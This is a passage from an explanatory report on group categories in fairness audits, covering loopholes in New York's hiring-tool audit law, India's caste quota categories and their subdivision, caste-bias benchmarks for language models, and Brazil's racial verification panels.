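**Leaving labels unknown.** In the last column of the table, the employer asks about race only after screening. Everyone the tool selected answers, but only one in ten of the rejected applicants do. All four groups follow this pattern, and nobody lies. The lowest impact ratio still rises from 0.50 to 0.88, because most of the rejected applicants are now "unknown". About 90% of the applicants with labels were selected, which leaves little room for a gap between groups.

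An employer could do this without meaning any harm, since people who have just been turned down have little reason to fill in a form. Under New York's rule, the audit would report 936 unknown applicants and pass. Reporting the selection rate among the unknown applicants as well would expose the problem, because here that rate would be zero. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this simple check, which New York does not currently require.

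They also calculated how far the missing people could change published results. If a group has n known applicants, s of them selected, and there are u unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

s / (n + u) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + u) / (n + u)

The lower limit assumes every unknown applicant belongs to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit assumes they all belong to it and were selected. In the city's first example, 170 of 390 black applicants were selected and there are 250 unknown applicants, so the rate for black applicants could be anywhere between 27% and 66%. If the white rate stays fixed, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with 0.84 in the audit.

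This method is deliberately extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. With it, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. They doubted that assumption too, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

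**Choosing the period or the data.** Suppose the employer updated its tool during the year. The tool selected 60 of 200 applicants from B (30%) before the update and 150 of 300 (50%) after it. If A's rate was 50% all year, B's ratio against A is 0.84 for the whole year and 1.00 for the months after the update. The employer has a fair argument for using the later months, since the older decisions came from a tool it no longer uses. But it could make the same kind of argument for almost any period with a favorable ratio.

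New York's guidance tells employers that an audit should explain any limit on the period or region its data covers, but does not restrict that choice. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 audit reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 report, while others used newer data or a mixture of old and new data.

An employer can also dilute its own record by pooling its data with that of other employers that use the same tool. The rule allows this even if they hire for different jobs. If the employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found two audits that showed nothing about how the tool treats real applicants. One used applicant scores from a random number generator, and the other used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

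**Choosing the reference group.** New York's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, which means the auditor had used a different benchmark. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting, whose method of combining data sometimes produced a different reference group. Another auditor used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

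Either choice can be made honestly, but it changes the audit's result. In the invented example, comparing every group with A would raise B's ratio from 0.63 to 0.84 and D's from 0.50 to 0.67, even with all four groups in the table. A company that compares every group with its largest one can describe this as the natural choice, and readers will often accept it.

New York's fixed list of categories prevents an auditor from merging B with a better-off group in the required table. The earlier example showed how much such choices matter, since only one of five groupings of the minority applicants passed. Where a company picks its own categories, merging is the easiest way to exploit the rules. Seven categories can be merged or kept separate in 877 ways, and even a company that considered only the dozen or so natural-sounding groupings would have a good chance of finding one that passes.

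A company can try several category schemes and report the one that gives the best result. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this with p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many analyses and publishes the one that gives the desired result. The paper describes two versions, in which the company either keeps the same fairness measure and adds or removes attributes until it likes the result, or keeps the same attribute and searches for a convenient measure.

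A demonstration of the first version used 100 invented people with 1,000 random yes/no attributes, and an algorithm designed to be equally accurate for everyone. By chance, the algorithm still appeared biased for or against some of the groups defined by these attributes. Someone who wanted to show bias could report the attributes with gaps, and someone who wanted to defend the algorithm could report the ones without.

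They then used a US survey of medical spending to train a model that predicts how much health care people use, and compared its results across 134 attributes. They also tested the race attribute on 12 measures. Four suggested bias against white people and eight suggested bias against black people, so a company could quote whichever result it preferred.

The standard protection is to demand stronger evidence when an auditor makes many comparisons. Meding and Hagendorff did this by widening their confidence intervals to account for all 134 comparisons. This stops people from presenting chance gaps as discrimination, but it can also help a company hide a real gap. On one measure, the model's error rate differed by 6.4 points between racial groups. The gap was statistically significant before the correction, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.1 points, but the corrected interval included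 zero. A company could therefore test race together with 133 irrelevant attributes, apply this correction, and report no significant racial gap.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend fixing the attributes in advance, which would prevent both tricks. They also suggest that researchers register their plan before they collect the data. Their paper deals more with the choice of attributes than with the categories within each one, but the remedy works equally well for a list of castes or regions. Someone other than the company needs to hold the plan, since the company could otherwise write several and show only one.

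New York's rule offers little protection here because an employer has to publish only its most recent audit, so it can commission a second one if it dislikes the first. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rule also doesn't settle whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. A company can also make that choice after seeing the results.

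### What New York employers published

Audits under New York's law give the best evidence of what companies do in practice. In the months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits for only 18 employers, and for 13 they found notices telling applicants about the tools.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which covers only software that weighs heavily in the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding an audit.

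Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But the audit firms interviewed for a companion study indicated that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of the firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why.

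The published audits are probably more favourable than the withheld ones. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from interviews and nobody outside the companies has seen the withheld reports. But companies have a financial incentive to withhold bad results. Penalties in New York run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year by the researchers' estimate, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

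The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues seems less favorable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. But this figure counts audits, while the other finding counts individual ratios. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so both findings can hold if many audits have one low ratio each. Some of these low ratios will also be the false alarms that come with many small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. In those comparisons, the groups are smaller and the choice of categories matters more.

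Wright and colleagues found that the reports omitted 20% of impact ratios under the 2% exclusion, mostly those of indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues found the same pattern for Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. An auditor who followed the rule honestly would often leave the same gap as one who wanted to hide something. Missing labels make this worse, because these groups often have so few labeled applicants that even a modest number of unlabeled ones could put their impact ratio almost anywhere.

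### Who checks the audits

The city does little to check whether employers publish audits at all. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance.

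According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. In a statement reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

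A regulator that fails to notice a missing audit is unlikely to notice that an employer collected its labels late or picked a convenient reference group. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register to which every employer must submit its audits, in a standard format and without overwriting old ones. Some employers currently post each new audit at the same web address as the last, so the earlier results are no longer visible there. A register would let outsiders see when an employer changed its period or reference group from one year to the next. It would not reveal analyses that the employer ran privately before choosing which one to publish.

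## What do India's caste quotas show about merging and splitting groups?

Since 1950, Indian governments have merged thousands of communities into a few official categories that carry quotas, and courts, commissions and protesters have argued over who benefits. India has also split some of these categories.

### How the quotas work

India reserves a share of public jobs and public university places for groups that its law treats as disadvantaged. The central government reserves 15% for the Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for the Scheduled Tribes and 27% for the Other Backward Classes (OBCs). The Scheduled Castes are mainly Dalit communities, and the Scheduled Tribes are mostly indigenous peoples. The OBCs are a wide range of other communities with low social status and little schooling.

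*The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* (Sharma, 2026) explains that "OBC" is an administrative category rather than the name of a caste. The constitution does not say which communities belong to it. B.R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting, told the Constituent Assembly that local governments would decide. The central government now has a list for each state, and states keep their own lists for their own purposes, so a community can be on one list but not the other. In 2025, for example, Jats, a farming community in northern India, counted as OBCs for jobs with the Delhi government but not for central government jobs in the same city.

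The lists of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes also differ from state to state. Religion affects eligibility too, but only for the Scheduled Castes. The 1950 order that created the list limited it to Hindus, with small exceptions, and Parliament extended it to all Sikh Dalits in 1956 and to Buddhists in 1990. A Dalit family that converts to Christianity or Islam loses the status, though many such converts qualify as OBCs instead. The family usually keeps its neighbours and often its surname, so an employer or software may still treat its members as Dalits. An audit that follows the official list would count any discrimination against them under a different group.

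The OBC quota also excludes the "creamy layer", meaning the better-off families within the listed communities. The Supreme Court made this a condition when it upheld the quota in 1992. The exclusion rules, issued in 1993, are based mainly on the rank of the parents' jobs. If job rank doesn't settle a family's status, an income limit applies, currently 800,000 rupees a year, not counting salaries and farm income.

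For years the government nevertheless counted the salaries of parents who worked for state-owned companies, banks and private firms. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that salary alone could not decide creamy layer status, according to SCC Online's *Creamy layer status of OBC candidates can't be decided on parental salary* (2026). It noted that the children of low-ranking civil servants kept the benefit even when their parents' pay rose above the limit. The government then asked the court to apply the ruling only to future cases. Its lawyer said that 370,000 OBC vacancies had been filled over the previous ten years, according to the order refusing the request, *Union Of India vs Rohith Nathan And Anr Etc* (Narasimha, 2026). The court did not change completed promotions or seniority, according to The New Indian Express' *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective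 application* (2026).

The candidates who brought the case had all passed the civil service exam. An audit of the exam using group labels from the quota records would have counted them as general category before the ruling and as OBC after it. The recorded OBC pass rate would have gone up, even though nobody's marks or caste had changed.

### What a single category hid

The OBC category is the clearest example of what merging conceals, because a government commission has examined it. The commission, led by the retired judge G. Rohini, began work in 2017. According to Mukherjee's *Rohini Commission decoded*, it examined more than 130,000 central jobs and university places that had gone to OBCs under the quota and found that 97% of them went to a quarter of the castes listed as OBC.

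ThePrint's *Less than 1% of OBC castes corner 50% reservation benefits* reports further details that members of the commission gave to the press. The table below shows how the places were divided among the 2,633 entries on the central list. The third row is the total minus the other rows.

| Entries on the central list | Number of entries | Share of entries | Share of reserved places |
|---|---|---|---|
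| Most successful | 10 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Next most successful | 38 | 1.4% | 25% |
| Middle | 608 | 23.1% | about 47% |
| Almost nothing | 994 | 37.8% | 2.68% |
| Nothing | 983 | 37.3% | 0% |

These figures depend on what counts as one community. Many entries name several communities, and the commission put the number of named communities at 5,000 to 6,000. The 983 entries without a single place are 37% of all entries but only about 20% of named communities. ThePrint got its headline figure of "less than 1%" by dividing some 40 entries by the number of named communities. The 48 most successful entries make up 1.8% of all entries.

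A more serious weakness of the commission's figures is that they count the people who won places but not those who applied. No census since 1931 has published figures for all castes, so nobody knows how large most of these communities are. Ten large communities might take a quarter of the places simply because they contain a quarter of the people. The smallest communities might also get no places by chance. If OBCs number roughly 500 million, the commission's sample contains about one place for every 3,800 people. A community of 4,000 would then get nothing about a third of the time even if every OBC had the same chance, though a community of 40,000 would almost always get at least one place.

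Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since three-quarters of the entries would then have to make up less than 3% of the OBC population. But the commission could not show how much of the gap reflects size, which an auditor would need to know.

Suppose an audit in India uses a single "backward classes" (OBC) category. A screening tool selects 600 of 3,000 OBC applicants (20%) and 25% of general applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.80 and the tool just passes. If the 600 selections were distributed across communities as the quota places were, only 16 would go to the 1,977 listed communities that got few or no places. If those communities supplied 300 of the OBC applicants, their selection rate would be about 5% and their impact ratio 0.21, while the other OBC applicants would have a ratio of 0.87. If they supplied only 80, their selection rate would be 20%, the same as other OBC applicants',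 and the single category would hide no disparity between the two groups.

Unlike the commission, the employer would have the list of applicants, so it could settle this question for its own tool. But it would have to record each applicant's community, not just "OBC".

A single category is even less informative where a quota applies to the decision itself. If the law gives OBCs 270 of every 1,000 places, an audit by official category mostly checks whether the employer followed the law. Any bias in how the tool ranks OBC applicants against one another would show up only in comparisons within the category. The roughly 1,900 least successful communities were getting about seven of every 270 reserved places, according to Deccan Herald's *Rohini Commission seeks 8-10 pc quota for OBCs*.

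Mukherjee reports that in a 2019 consultation paper, the commission proposed dividing the 27% into three bands, with 10 points for communities that had received nothing, 10 for those with partial benefits and 7 for the most successful. *Caste Census and Sub-Classification within Reservations*, published by Law and Other Things, reports that the commission delivered its final report on 31 July 2023, after 13 extensions, but the government did not make the findings public. Eleven states and territories already subdivide their own OBC quotas. Bihar, for instance, reserves 18% of state jobs for 113 "extremely backward" castes and 12% for 33 others. An auditor using Bihar's list would therefore see a difference between these groups that the central list does not show.

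### The 2024 ruling on the Scheduled Castes

In 1975, Punjab reserved half of its Scheduled Caste quota for two communities, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs. In 2004, in a case from Andhra Pradesh, the Supreme Court ruled that the Scheduled Castes were a single class that states could not divide. Punjab's policy was struck down two years later. Punjab then passed a new law, which its High Court also struck down, and the state appealed.

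On 1 August 2024 the Supreme Court overruled the 2004 decision by six votes to one. Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories* sets out the reasoning of both sides. Chief Justice Chandrachud argued that the constitution's promise of equality means treating people alike when their situations are alike. He wrote that historical and empirical evidence indicated that castes on the list were in very different situations. A state that gives some of them preference does not add any caste to the list or remove one.

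Justice Trivedi, who dissented, held that the list gives every caste on it the same legal status, whatever their earlier differences. Only Parliament may alter the list, and in her view a state that prefers some listed castes is in effect altering it.

The judges disagreed about what the category is for. If it describes people in similar conditions, evidence that their conditions differ is a reason to split it, but if it is a status that Parliament confers, that evidence is irrelevant, at least for a state government. Trivedi's objection does not apply to an audit, because reporting results for each caste separately changes nobody's status and takes no place from anyone.

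Many Dalit leaders, including Mayawati, a former chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, also opposed the ruling on political grounds, and Dalit and tribal groups called a national strike for 21 August 2024. They feared that subdivision would set Dalit communities against one another and let governing parties reward the communities that voted for them. An auditor should take this objection more seriously than the constitutional one, because publishing results by caste could feed the same rivalry.

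India's Supreme Court lets a state split a caste quota only if the state shows, with data, that the castes it singles out are more disadvantaged and less well represented than the rest. Nath's short concurring opinion in *State of Punjab v Davinder Singh* (2024) repeats that empirical evidence is necessary. Castes with similar levels of disadvantage should stay together, and a state may not give every caste its own share or give the whole quota to one subgroup.

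These limits would work quite well as rules for an auditor worried about both hidden gaps and false alarms. But a government that has recorded only "Scheduled Caste" for decades has no figures to justify a split, and neither does a company that records only "SC".

Chandrachud added that if one caste fills the junior posts and another the senior ones, a simple count of posts can make them look equally well represented. An audit that pools decisions about cleaners and managers would have the same problem.

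The ruling also lets states choose what happens to places that a subgroup can't fill. A state can give them to other Scheduled Castes in the same year or hold them over for the same subgroup. This choice matters because quotas do go unfilled. OBCs hold only about 20% of central government jobs against a quota of 27%, according to Business Standard's *Understanding sub-categorisation of OBCs and Justice G Rohini Commission*.

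### What states have done since

Haryana moved first, in November 2024, dividing its 20% quota in government jobs equally between 36 "deprived" Scheduled Castes and the rest. Telangana and Andhra Pradesh followed in April 2025, each with its own three groups.

Telangana and Andhra Pradesh were a single state until 2014, and each lists 59 Scheduled Castes. Telangana divides them into groups of 15, 18 and 26 castes, with quotas of 1%, 9% and 5%. Andhra Pradesh divides them into groups of 12, 18 and 29, with quotas of 1%, 6.5% and 7.5%. The quotas differ largely because Madigas outnumber Malas in Telangana, while the reverse is true in Andhra Pradesh. Both schemes may be reasonable, but the law gives an auditor no single set of Scheduled Caste subgroups to use for a hiring tool that operates in both states.

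Karnataka shows how easily a court can undo a split. In August 2025 the state's cabinet agreed to divide a 17% Scheduled Caste quota into shares of 6%, 6% and 5%. The quota had been 15% until a 2022 law raised it along with the tribal quota. The state's High Court struck down that law on 12 October 2026 because it broke the Supreme Court's 50% ceiling on reservations, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC strikes down 56% reservation* (2026). Outlook India's *Karnataka To Ask PM Modi For Ninth Schedule Shield* (2026) reports that the state will pursue the case in the Supreme Court and wants the prime minister to place the law in the Ninth Schedule, a part of the constitution that gives laws some protection from the courts.

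The central government has not subdivided its own Scheduled Caste quota. *Reservation in Jobs*, the Ministry of Law and Justice's reply to a parliamentary question, describes the ruling as also allowing subdivision of the Scheduled Tribes. Four of the judges also favoured excluding better-off Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe families from the quotas, as happens with OBCs, but the central cabinet rejected this within days.

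### Campaigns to join a list

Communities also campaign to change how governments group them. A person who lies about caste risks a criminal charge, but a community that persuades the government to list it gains the benefit legally and permanently for all its members. Those already on the list then face more competition, because the quota usually stays the same size. They have good reason to resist, especially when the newcomers are better educated than they are.

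The Marathas, a farming community that makes up roughly a third of Maharashtra's population, have supplied many of the state's chief ministers. Official inquiries in 1980, 2000 and 2008 declined to class them as backward. A state commission in 2018 concluded that they were, and the state gave them a 16% quota that November. The Bombay High Court cut it to 12% in education and 13% in jobs in June 2019. The Supreme Court struck it down on 5 May 2021, finding no exceptional circumstances to justify exceeding the 50% ceiling.

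The campaign then turned to the existing OBC quota. In 2023 an activist, Manoj Jarange-Patil, began a series of hunger strikes to demand that Marathas receive certificates as Kunbis, a related farming caste already on the OBC list. This would avoid the ceiling, since the total quota would not grow, but existing OBCs would have to share their quota with Marathas. In February 2024 the state tried to satisfy both sides with a new, separate Maratha quota of 10%, which opponents soon challenged in court. After another hunger strike in Mumbai, the state agreed on 2 September 2025 to use old records from the princely state of Hyderabad to help Marathas in one region prove Kunbi descent. OBC organisations protested and challenged that decision in court too.

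In a hypothetical audit, a tool screens 1,000 applicants in Maharashtra and selects 128 of 400 from existing OBC communities (32%), 132 of 300 Marathas (44%) and 135 of 300 others (45%). With the Marathas in the general category, that category's selection rate is 44.5% and the OBC impact ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule. If all the Marathas are reclassified as OBCs, the OBC rate rises to 37% and the ratio to 0.83, which passes, although existing OBC applicants still have a 32% chance of selection and no individual has made a false claim.

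Campaigners for the Meiteis, the majority group in the north-eastern state of Manipur, have sought Scheduled Tribe status for more than a decade. Most Meiteis already qualify as OBCs and some as Scheduled Castes. Tribal status would open the tribal quota to them and, they hope, protect their land and culture. The Meiteis live mainly in the central valley, and the change could also let them buy land in the hills, which make up about 90% of the state and where the law restricts sales to outsiders. The Kuki and Naga peoples who live in the hills already have tribal status, and many fear losing quota places and land to the Meiteis.

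On 27 March 2023 the Manipur High Court directed the state government to consider recommending the Meiteis for the Scheduled Tribes list. Tribal students marched in protest on 3 May, and fighting broke out that day between Meiteis and Kukis. The violence has killed more than 250 people and driven some 60,000 from their homes. The Meitei demand for tribal status was the immediate trigger, but disputes over evictions from forest land, migration from Myanmar and the drug trade had been building for longer. The High Court deleted the direction on 21 February 2024, ruling that courts have no power to change the list. The Meiteis are still not on it.

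An auditor who puts Meitei applicants under "tribal" or "non-tribal" would take a position in that conflict. Recording the community's name instead avoids part of the problem, because the auditor can recalculate the results under any current or future list. The 2027 census will similarly record the caste that people outside the Scheduled lists report. But the name is more sensitive than the category, and a leaked file of community names could do serious harm in a place like Manipur.

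### What AI researchers have tested

Research on AI fairness came late to caste. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, by Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), is an early and influential paper on the subject. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them based in India, who worked with marginalised Indian communities, and studied AI systems already in use in the country. They pointed out that most fairness research looked at race and gender, the two divisions that dominate American debate, and ignored groups such as Dalits and Adivasis, the indigenous peoples of South Asia.

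Their main argument was that adding caste to the list of attributes is not enough. They found that Indian data often misrepresents people, partly because half the population had no internet access, and that models fit middle-class men best. They warned that adjusting a model's outputs for Indian groups could be "window dressing" if the communities had no power over its use. They also noted that reservations call for new ways of evaluating fairness. The interviews are good evidence of experienced people's concerns, but the respondents spoke on behalf of the communities, and the study did not measure how any system treated different castes.

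Researchers have since measured these biases, mostly in language models. *FairI Tales* (2025) has the widest list of categories, with 85 identity groups that include castes, religions, regions and tribes. It tested 14 models on everyday scenarios and found strong bias against marginalised groups. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as Indian weddings. Dominant religious and caste groups appeared far more often than their share of the population, even when the prompts encouraged variety. That model is now old, but the researcher Siva Mathiyazhagan described a similar pattern in Context's *Racist, sexist, casteist*, saying that chatbots asked to name 20 Indian doctors and professors mostly gave surnames of dominant Hindu castes.

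*AMBEDKAR* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias as a model generates text, tests models for bias about individual communities by having them fill in a missing word. DeepSeek V3 favoured Brahmins and Banias, two dominant castes, and underrepresented Valmikis and Chamars, two Dalit ones. The comparison covers Hindu castes and communities, so it would miss caste among Muslims and Christians. Some of the test items are also doubtful. In one, a model is scored as biased if it names the Kshatriyas as the caste whose physical power made them India's nobility, which is close to the textbook definition of "Kshatriya".

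*IndiCASA* (2025) prompts models about a family's home life, varying the family's caste, and scores each model's bias from 0 to 100. Its five categories are caste, religion, disability, gender and socioeconomic status, which leaves out region and tribe. It also treats caste and religion separately, which makes it hard to see how a model treats a Dalit Christian.

The most recent of these tests, *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), indicates a person's group through typical characteristics without naming it. Its ambiguous questions give no basis for choosing between two people, and a model scores higher the more often it picks the stereotyped answer anyway. Caste had the highest average score among open-weight models (those anyone can download), at 0.60, ranging from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Two closed models did better, with 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.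 When the text contained the answer, caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.

The gap between those last two results matters for hiring and lending. A model that reads a full application may have enough information to ignore caste, but one that guesses quickly from a surname and a village may not. A single caste score for each model also can't show whether the bias falls equally on all Dalit communities. The paper calls caste discrimination specific to India, but it also exists in Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka and among South Asians abroad. Seattle banned it in 2023 after complaints, some from engineers in the technology industry.

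Even 85 groups are few compared with the 2,633 entries on the central OBC list. Stereotype tests also tend to favour communities that people have written a lot about, since a stereotype has to exist in text before a model can repeat it. The 983 entries that got no places are probably among the least written about, and a model's training data may contain nothing about them except their names.

None of these tests measures a selection rate, so they can't show whether a particular hiring tool rejects too many Valmikis. The quotas do not cover private companies, which have no general duty to record their applicants' caste, and most of them could not audit their selection rates by caste today.

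## Who decides whether a person belongs to a group?

An Indian company that wanted to audit its hiring by caste would have to decide how to determine each applicant's caste. It could ask applicants for their caste, ask to see a certificate, let recruiters guess, or have software infer caste from surnames. These are the four common methods, and some applicants would be placed in different groups depending on which one the company used.

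| Assignment rule | What it measures | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | How people describe themselves on a particular form | The person | People skip the question or give the answer that pays |
| Certificate | Whether an office or community has accepted a claim | The issuer | Eligible people lack papers, and official lists leave communities out |
| Observer classification | How a person looks to particular observers | Whoever picks the observers | Observers disagree, and photographs mislead |
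| Proxy inference | How common a group is among people with a similar name or address | Whoever builds the model | People with untypical names land in the wrong group, usually without knowing |

Official records, self-identification and other people's guesses can put the same person in different groups, even when each method works as intended. Dalits who convert to Christianity, for example, lose their Scheduled Caste status. For such a convert, the official record correctly gives her legal status, her own answer shows how she sees herself, and a recruiter's guess from her surname best predicts how employers will treat her.

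A single law can use different rules for different groups. Brazil's law on quotas in federal jobs, *Lei Nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (Imprensa Nacional, 2025), requires a further check on people who declare themselves preto (black) or pardo (brown or mixed). Indigenous applicants instead need recognition from an indigenous community. No equivalent community could vouch for someone being pardo, so Brazil uses observers.

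### Why Brazil added observers

Brazilian universities began introducing racial quotas in the early 2000s, and until 2016 most of them accepted whatever race applicants declared. This was partly a political choice, according to *Seeing Race Like a State* (Moraes Silva, Daflon and Giraut, 2023). Opponents called quotas a threat to people's identity and privacy, and supporters could answer that only applicants themselves would decide their race.

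By the early 2010s, black student groups were complaining that white students were taking reserved places. In 2018 a newspaper asked 63 federal universities about this. Of the 53 that replied, 21 had received allegations of fraud, and they were investigating 595 students. Most of these students lost their places, though many later got them back through legal appeals.

The usual view in Brazil is that discrimination there follows appearance, which is an argument against checking applicants' ancestry. The sociologist Oracy Nogueira argued in the 1950s that blackness was a matter of origin in the United States and of looks in Brazil. On this view, an employer reacts to an applicant's skin, hair and face, and neither knows nor cares who the grandparents were. An ancestry test would also exclude very few people, because so many Brazilians can point to a black ancestor. In one campaign, black students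 challenged the use of ancestry by holding up signs asking whether having a white grandmother made them white.

Moraes Silva and colleagues illustrate a weakness in this argument with the case of a candidate for Brazil's diplomatic school. He first defended his claim to a quota place by pointing to his black grandfather. If employers had rejected his grandfather for being black, the family might be poorer today, whatever the grandson looks like. But only appearance counted, so in his appeal he compared his skin tone with those of Halle Berry and Tiger Woods.

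Brazil's Supreme Court accepted verification panels in 2012. Government rules of 2016 and 2018 made the panels compulsory for federal jobs and required them to consider only appearance. Universities could choose whether to use panels for undergraduate admissions. Moraes Silva and colleagues found permanent panels at 35 federal institutions, about a third of the total, and 34 of these used appearance as a criterion.

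### How a panel works

*Instrução Normativa Conjunta MGI/MIR/MPI Nº 261, de 27 de junho de 2025* (Ministério da Gestão e da Inovação em Serviços Públicos, 2025) sets the current procedure for federal jobs in Brazil. Candidates for the 25% of posts reserved for negros (pretos and pardos) declare their colour when they register. Those who do well enough in the exam then go before a panel, even if their marks would have won them an unreserved post.

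The panel has five members, who must be diverse in gender, colour and, where possible, region of origin. All must have taken a course or workshop on racial equality. The candidate normally appears in person, and a camera films the candidate but not the panel. The members may consider only how the candidate looks that day. They must ignore old photographs, birth certificates, the decisions of earlier panels, and any evidence from ancestry or from genetic or medical reports.

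The instruction does not say which features matter. *Os desafios das comissões de heteroidentificação* (Miguel, 2026) reports that panels at two universities in São Paulo state look at skin colour, hair texture and facial features. Straightened hair or a shaved head can change a panel's impression. One reason to leave the criteria vague is that detailed ones can provoke objections. In 2016 a federal institute in Pará gave its evaluators a form that covered the shape of the nose, jaw and skull and the colour of the gums, and critics accused it of reviving nineteenth-century eugenics.

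Each panel member records a judgement on a separate form, without talking to the other members or to the candidate. The candidate may not argue the case aloud. A rejected candidate can appeal to three new members, who watch the film and read the first panel's opinion and the written appeal. Their decision is final. Rejected candidates can still compete for the unreserved posts if their marks are high enough, and they face further penalties only if the authorities find fraud or bad faith.

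The panel's decision applies only to that one competition. A candidate can therefore be negro for one federal job and not for the next.

### How many votes it takes to reject someone

Brazil has held two national civil-service exams, in which many federal agencies recruit at once. João Pedro Campos, a lawyer for rejected candidates, told Lavocat (2026, *O impasse da heteroidentificação*) that a majority of the panel could reject a candidate in the first exam, in 2024, but that rejection required a unanimous vote in the second, in 2025.

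The instruction the government issued in June 2025, between the two exams, is a little less generous. The panel still decides by majority, but the candidate's declaration stands if the first panel and the appeal panel both reject it by split votes. A candidate who loses 3–2 and does not appeal is removed from the quota list. Candidates with equal support can also get different results. Someone who loses 4–1 and then 2–1 stays on the list, while someone who loses 3–2 and then 3–0 does not, although two of the eight evaluators supported each of them.

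The voting rule matters most when observers disagree about a candidate's appearance. The table shows the chance of rejection for two invented candidates. Any given evaluator has a 50% chance of seeing the first as negro and a 10% chance of seeing the second that way. The University of São Paulo uses a simple majority of five, and the Federal University of ABC uses a unanimous vote of three.

| Rule for rejection | Candidate whom half of evaluators see as negro | Candidate whom a tenth of evaluators see as negro |
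|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 50% | 99% |
| Majority of five, then majority of three on appeal | 25% | 96% |
| Unanimous vote of three | 13% | 73% |
| Federal rule of June 2025, with an appeal | 7% | 87% |
| Unanimous vote of five | 3% | 59% |

These figures hold only if evaluators judge independently. In practice, evaluators share many perceptions, so the true differences between the rules are probably smaller. The federal rule still looks like a good compromise, because it protects the candidate who divides evaluators far better than two majority votes would and rejects most candidates whom nearly everyone sees as white.

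A lenient voting rule does not help much if the panel can't explain its decisions. After the first exam, the federal prosecutors' office (Ministério Público Federal) criticised the panels' procedures in its *Recomendação Conjunta N. 1/2025* (2025). Candidates had complained of receiving a form with only the result, "not classified" as negro, and no reasons. The organisers had published the evaluators' names the night before the panels met, about two weeks late. The online appeal form left too little room for an argument and did not accept attachments. So many candidates sued that courts reached contradictory decisions on identical cases.

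The prosecutors also relied on a Supreme Court ruling that self-declaration should prevail where there is reasonable doubt about a candidate's appearance. The government wrote the same principle into *Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025). A 3–2 vote seems a clear sign of reasonable doubt, which is a strong argument for requiring more than a simple majority to reject a candidate's self-declaration.

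Complaints continued after the second exam. Lavocat's article, published on 3 December 2026, describes two rejected candidates. Helena Oliveira, a 56-year-old social worker who sat the first exam, says she has seen herself as black since childhood and has suffered prejudice for it. She says nothing was as cruel as having to prove who she is. Raphael Ribeiro, 27, had come first for a post as a psychologist at the social security institute when a panel in the second exam rejected him. Campos, who represents Oliveira and six others, says candidates stood before the evaluators for a few seconds.

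These accounts come from people who lost and from their lawyer, so they don't show how often panels make mistakes. Appeals give a better idea. At the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 2020, the panel saw 1,270 applicants and rejected 306. Of these, 296 appealed and 98 won, so about a third of the first rejections were overturned. At the University of São Paulo, rejected applicants filed 103 lawsuits between 2023 and 2025, according to a study that Miguel summarises. The judges' view of the procedure seems to have changed more than the procedure did. In a sample of 79 cases, the university won 80% of the decisions in 2023, applicants won 55% in 2024, and no applicant won in 2025, when the sample had only five cases.

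### A panel for Congress

Brazilian politicians need only declare their race, even though parties have had to give black candidates a share of public campaign funds since 2020. Miguel (2026) reports in *A dança das autodeclarações raciais nas eleições* that more than 2,000 repeat candidates declared a different colour in 2026 than they had before.

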